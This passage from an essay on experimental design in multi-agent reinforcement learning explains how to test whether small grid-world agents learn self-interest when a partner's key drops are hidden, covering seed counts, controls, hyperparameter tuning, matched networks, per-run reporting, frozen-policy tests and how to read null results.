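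The number of runs needed also depends on how much training varies with the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the random events in a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives about 16 seeds per set-up for detecting a 5-point difference between two set-ups, 44 for a 3-point difference and 99 for a 2-point difference. Those figures correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Small groups of learners can vary far more, since one run may settle into dropping the key and the next into keeping it. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 20-point interaction with 80 per cent power takes about 50 seeds in each of the four conditions compared.

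Doing this at every combination of memory and partner would take 800 runs. Malenfant and Richards's policy-gradient runs each took at most four days on two processors for 10,000 episodes, so the whole design would take up to 6,400 processor-days. A laboratory with less computing power could halve that by giving every agent memory instead of varying it.

### Controls

The first control tests whether one agent can solve the task alone. Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple so that a learner's failure to pursue an incentive was unlikely to come from a lack of capacity. Malenfant and Richards's single-agent version shows only that an agent can use a key, whereas this experiment depends on whether it can learn to give one up. A closer check would give a lone agent an automatic reward of 1.0 about 40 steps after it opens its door and puts the key down. Selfishness couldn't explain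 a failure in this version, because no other agent would be there to benefit.

Estimates of how many people misunderstand a public-goods game can depend heavily on which comprehension check is used. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, criticised a study that made people pass a quiz on the rules and then reported that no more than 4 per cent misunderstood the game. In one of its experiments, 74 per cent of those who had passed the quiz got a different comprehension question wrong.

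Experimenters should run agents that move at random in every condition as a baseline. These agents drop the key fairly often by chance, so a trained agent can drop it less often than they do simply because it has learned to hold on to useful objects. An agent that never picks up the key can't drop it, so Malenfant and Richards also measured how often agents dropped the key once they had picked it up.

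#### Tuning without choosing the answer

Learning rates and similar settings can decide whether agents cooperate, so each condition needs a comparable search for good settings, and the range of settings tried should be reported. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this doesn't require giving every learner the same settings. The search may also have to continue after scores stop improving much. In the robot-control tasks of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the ranking of algorithms still depended on the amount of tuning after the best scores had begun to level off.

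The criterion for choosing settings can also bias the result. Choosing settings that maximise the group's reward favours cooperative agents, which is how Krueger and colleagues' outer training loop produced cooperation. Choosing settings that maximise one agent's reward may instead favour agents that exploit their partners. The safest course is to tune on the solo version of the task, where there is nobody to cooperate with or exploit, and then check that the main result holds under a few other settings.

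Picking the best of many settings also inflates the result. If 100 settings were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the top scorer would look about 12 points better than it was. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose the settings on one group of seeds and run them again on new ones. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) adds that the tuning itself should use several seeds, since a setting may do well on one seed by chance.

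#### Keeping the networks alike

Showing an agent more information usually makes its input larger, which changes the network as well as what the agent observes. In the original task, the policy-gradient network receives 27 numbers per step, and the visible condition would add one more. The hidden condition should therefore also receive 28 numbers, with the last always 0. A further check would replace that 0 with values from other episodes, which occur with the same frequencies as the real values but carry no information about the current episode.

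Memory should be isolated in the same way. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, when controlling simulated robots, networks with memory and a partial view often beat networks with a full view but no memory. The type of network mattered more than the missing information. In the key task, the agents without memory could therefore use the same recurrent network as the others, with its internal state reset after every step. Tao and colleagues also found that wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment generally improved performance, so both should be the same in every condition.

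When the networks are the same size, the experimenter can start matching runs from identical weights. Tessera and colleagues did this by pairing runs with and without memory by seed, and they tested the differences within pairs.

#### Reporting each agent and each run

The results should report each agent's rewards separately, because group totals can hide large differences between the agents, as they did in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. In the key task, the agent that moves first has the better chance of the 0.5. The same agent should therefore move first throughout a run, with the roles reversed in half of the runs.

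Each training run counts as one piece of evidence, because a thousand test episodes with one trained pair describe that pair precisely but give little evidence about what another seed would produce. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few when results are skewed. It also distinguishes a confidence interval, which shows how well the experimenter knows the mean, from a tolerance interval, which shows how much individual runs differ. If the agent always drops the key in half the runs and never does in the other half, a narrow confidence interval around 50 per cent describes none of them, so it is worth plotting every run.

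Common ways of calculating the interval can also fail. *Position* (2024) concluded that bootstrapped confidence intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, need at least 100 seeds for each pair of algorithm and environment to be trustworthy when comparing algorithms across many environments. The key task is a simpler comparison, but an experimenter could check the chosen interval by simulating data with the expected spread and counting how often the interval contains the true value.

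### Testing for a disposition with frozen policies

To look for learned self-interest, the experimenter freezes the agents' weights after training and places the agents in situations they haven't met. If the agents kept learning, they would adapt to the new rewards, and their behaviour would then reflect the new incentive.

The first test is to restore the information that was hidden in training. But if an input was always 0, training never adjusted its weights, so switching it on feeds the network arbitrary noise. An agent that ignores the signal, or reacts oddly to it, may just not have learned what it means. One solution is to show the drops in a random half of the training episodes, with a second input that indicates whether the signal is working. Another is to restore the information through inputs the agent has already learned to use, for instance by rearranging the room so that the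 partner and its door are within the agent's nine-square view.

If an agent then starts dropping the key where doing so pays, the missing information had held it back. If it keeps the key with a reliable partner in plain view, it has acquired a habit that costs it reward. Neither result demonstrates self-interest. That requires situations in which the agent's own payoff and the pair's total point to different actions:

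| Test situation | Agent's gain from dropping | Partner's gain | Policy that favours its own payoff | Policy that favours the pair's total | Habit of keeping keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual bonus, reliable partner | +0.95 | +1.5 | drops | drops | keeps |
| No bonus, usual cost | −0.05 | +0.5 | keeps | drops | keeps |
| No bonus, no cost | 0 | +0.5 | either | drops | keeps |
| Agent gets 0.05 for dropping, partner gets 0.5 only if the agent holds on | +0.05 | −0.5 | drops | keeps | keeps |

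The last row is the most useful because a self-interested agent would give up the key there. An agent that keeps the key in all four situations looks selfish in the first three, but its behaviour doesn't follow its payoff.

A frozen policy can respond to new payoffs only if its observations include them. The floor colour could show a drop's effect on the agent's own reward, and the colour of the partner's door could show its effect on the partner's. In training, the colours would appear only in combinations where the same action is best for the agent and for the pair. The agent could then earn full reward by maximising either its own reward or the pair's, and the tests in the second and fourth rows would show which rule it had learned. The meanings of the colours should change from run to run, since some colours may be easier for an agent to learn. Some tests should also check whether the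 agent is merely following cues, a possibility that Che and Wu's rewritten payoff display left open. In these tests, the floor colour would show the partner's payoff, and a visible sign that the agent has learned to read would mark the change.

Changing an agent's partners is a separate test from changing its payoffs. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests trained agents in a familiar environment with individuals they never met in training, so an unfamiliar map is unlikely to explain a poor result. The key task could do the same with partners that are slow, always take the key first, or never use it. A self-interested agent should stop giving up the 0.05 for a partner that never uses the key, once it has had a chance to recognise that partner.

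Behaviour that stays the same with every partner is weak evidence of a preference. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* describes groups trained to value one another's rewards, in which some agents did the work that benefited everyone regardless of how the group's membership changed. The paper treats this as a failure to learn a general policy. An agent that always keeps the key could have failed in the same way.

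The same paper offers a way to check that the tests can detect a preference at all. Its agents learn from

U = r − w |θ\* − θ|

where r is the agent's own reward, w sets the strength of the preference, and θ is the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The target θ\* is 0° for an agent that prefers all the reward to go to itself, 45° for an equal split and 90° for one that prefers it all to go to the others. The experimenter could train some agents with a target of 0° and some with 90°, freeze them and give them the four tests. If the results don't separate these two groups, the tests can't be relied on to find a preference that nobody put there.

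### What a null result would show

Suppose the estimated interaction is 2 points, with 50 seeds per condition and a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95 per cent interval then runs from about −12 to +16, so an interaction of 20 points is unlikely but one of 10 is quite possible. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side of the estimate takes about 96 seeds per condition. The experimenter should decide beforehand which interactions would be too small to matter, and claim there is no interaction only if the whole interval falls within that range.

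A narrow interval around zero would count against the idea that hiding drops makes these learners more selfish when their rewards are separate, but only if the agents in the visible condition had used the signal. The experimenter can check this by switching the signal on and off after training. If the agents ignored it, the two conditions were the same in practice.

The result also wouldn't extend to every kind of hidden information. Each episode of the key task needs only one useful drop, so an agent can never repay or punish a partner. In the partner-selection experiments, information about past behaviour mattered because agents could act on it later. Testing that case would require doors that lock again several times within an episode, and agents that take turns going first and remember who left the key.

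A null result in the frozen-policy tests is even weaker evidence. Agents that choose almost at random in the four situations may have no preference, or they may not have understood the colours. If the agents trained with known preferences pass the tests, the colours are at least learnable. Even then, the finding would apply only to small networks trained from scratch on a four-by-four grid. With language models, an experimenter would have to run the same tests before and after training to find out what the training added.
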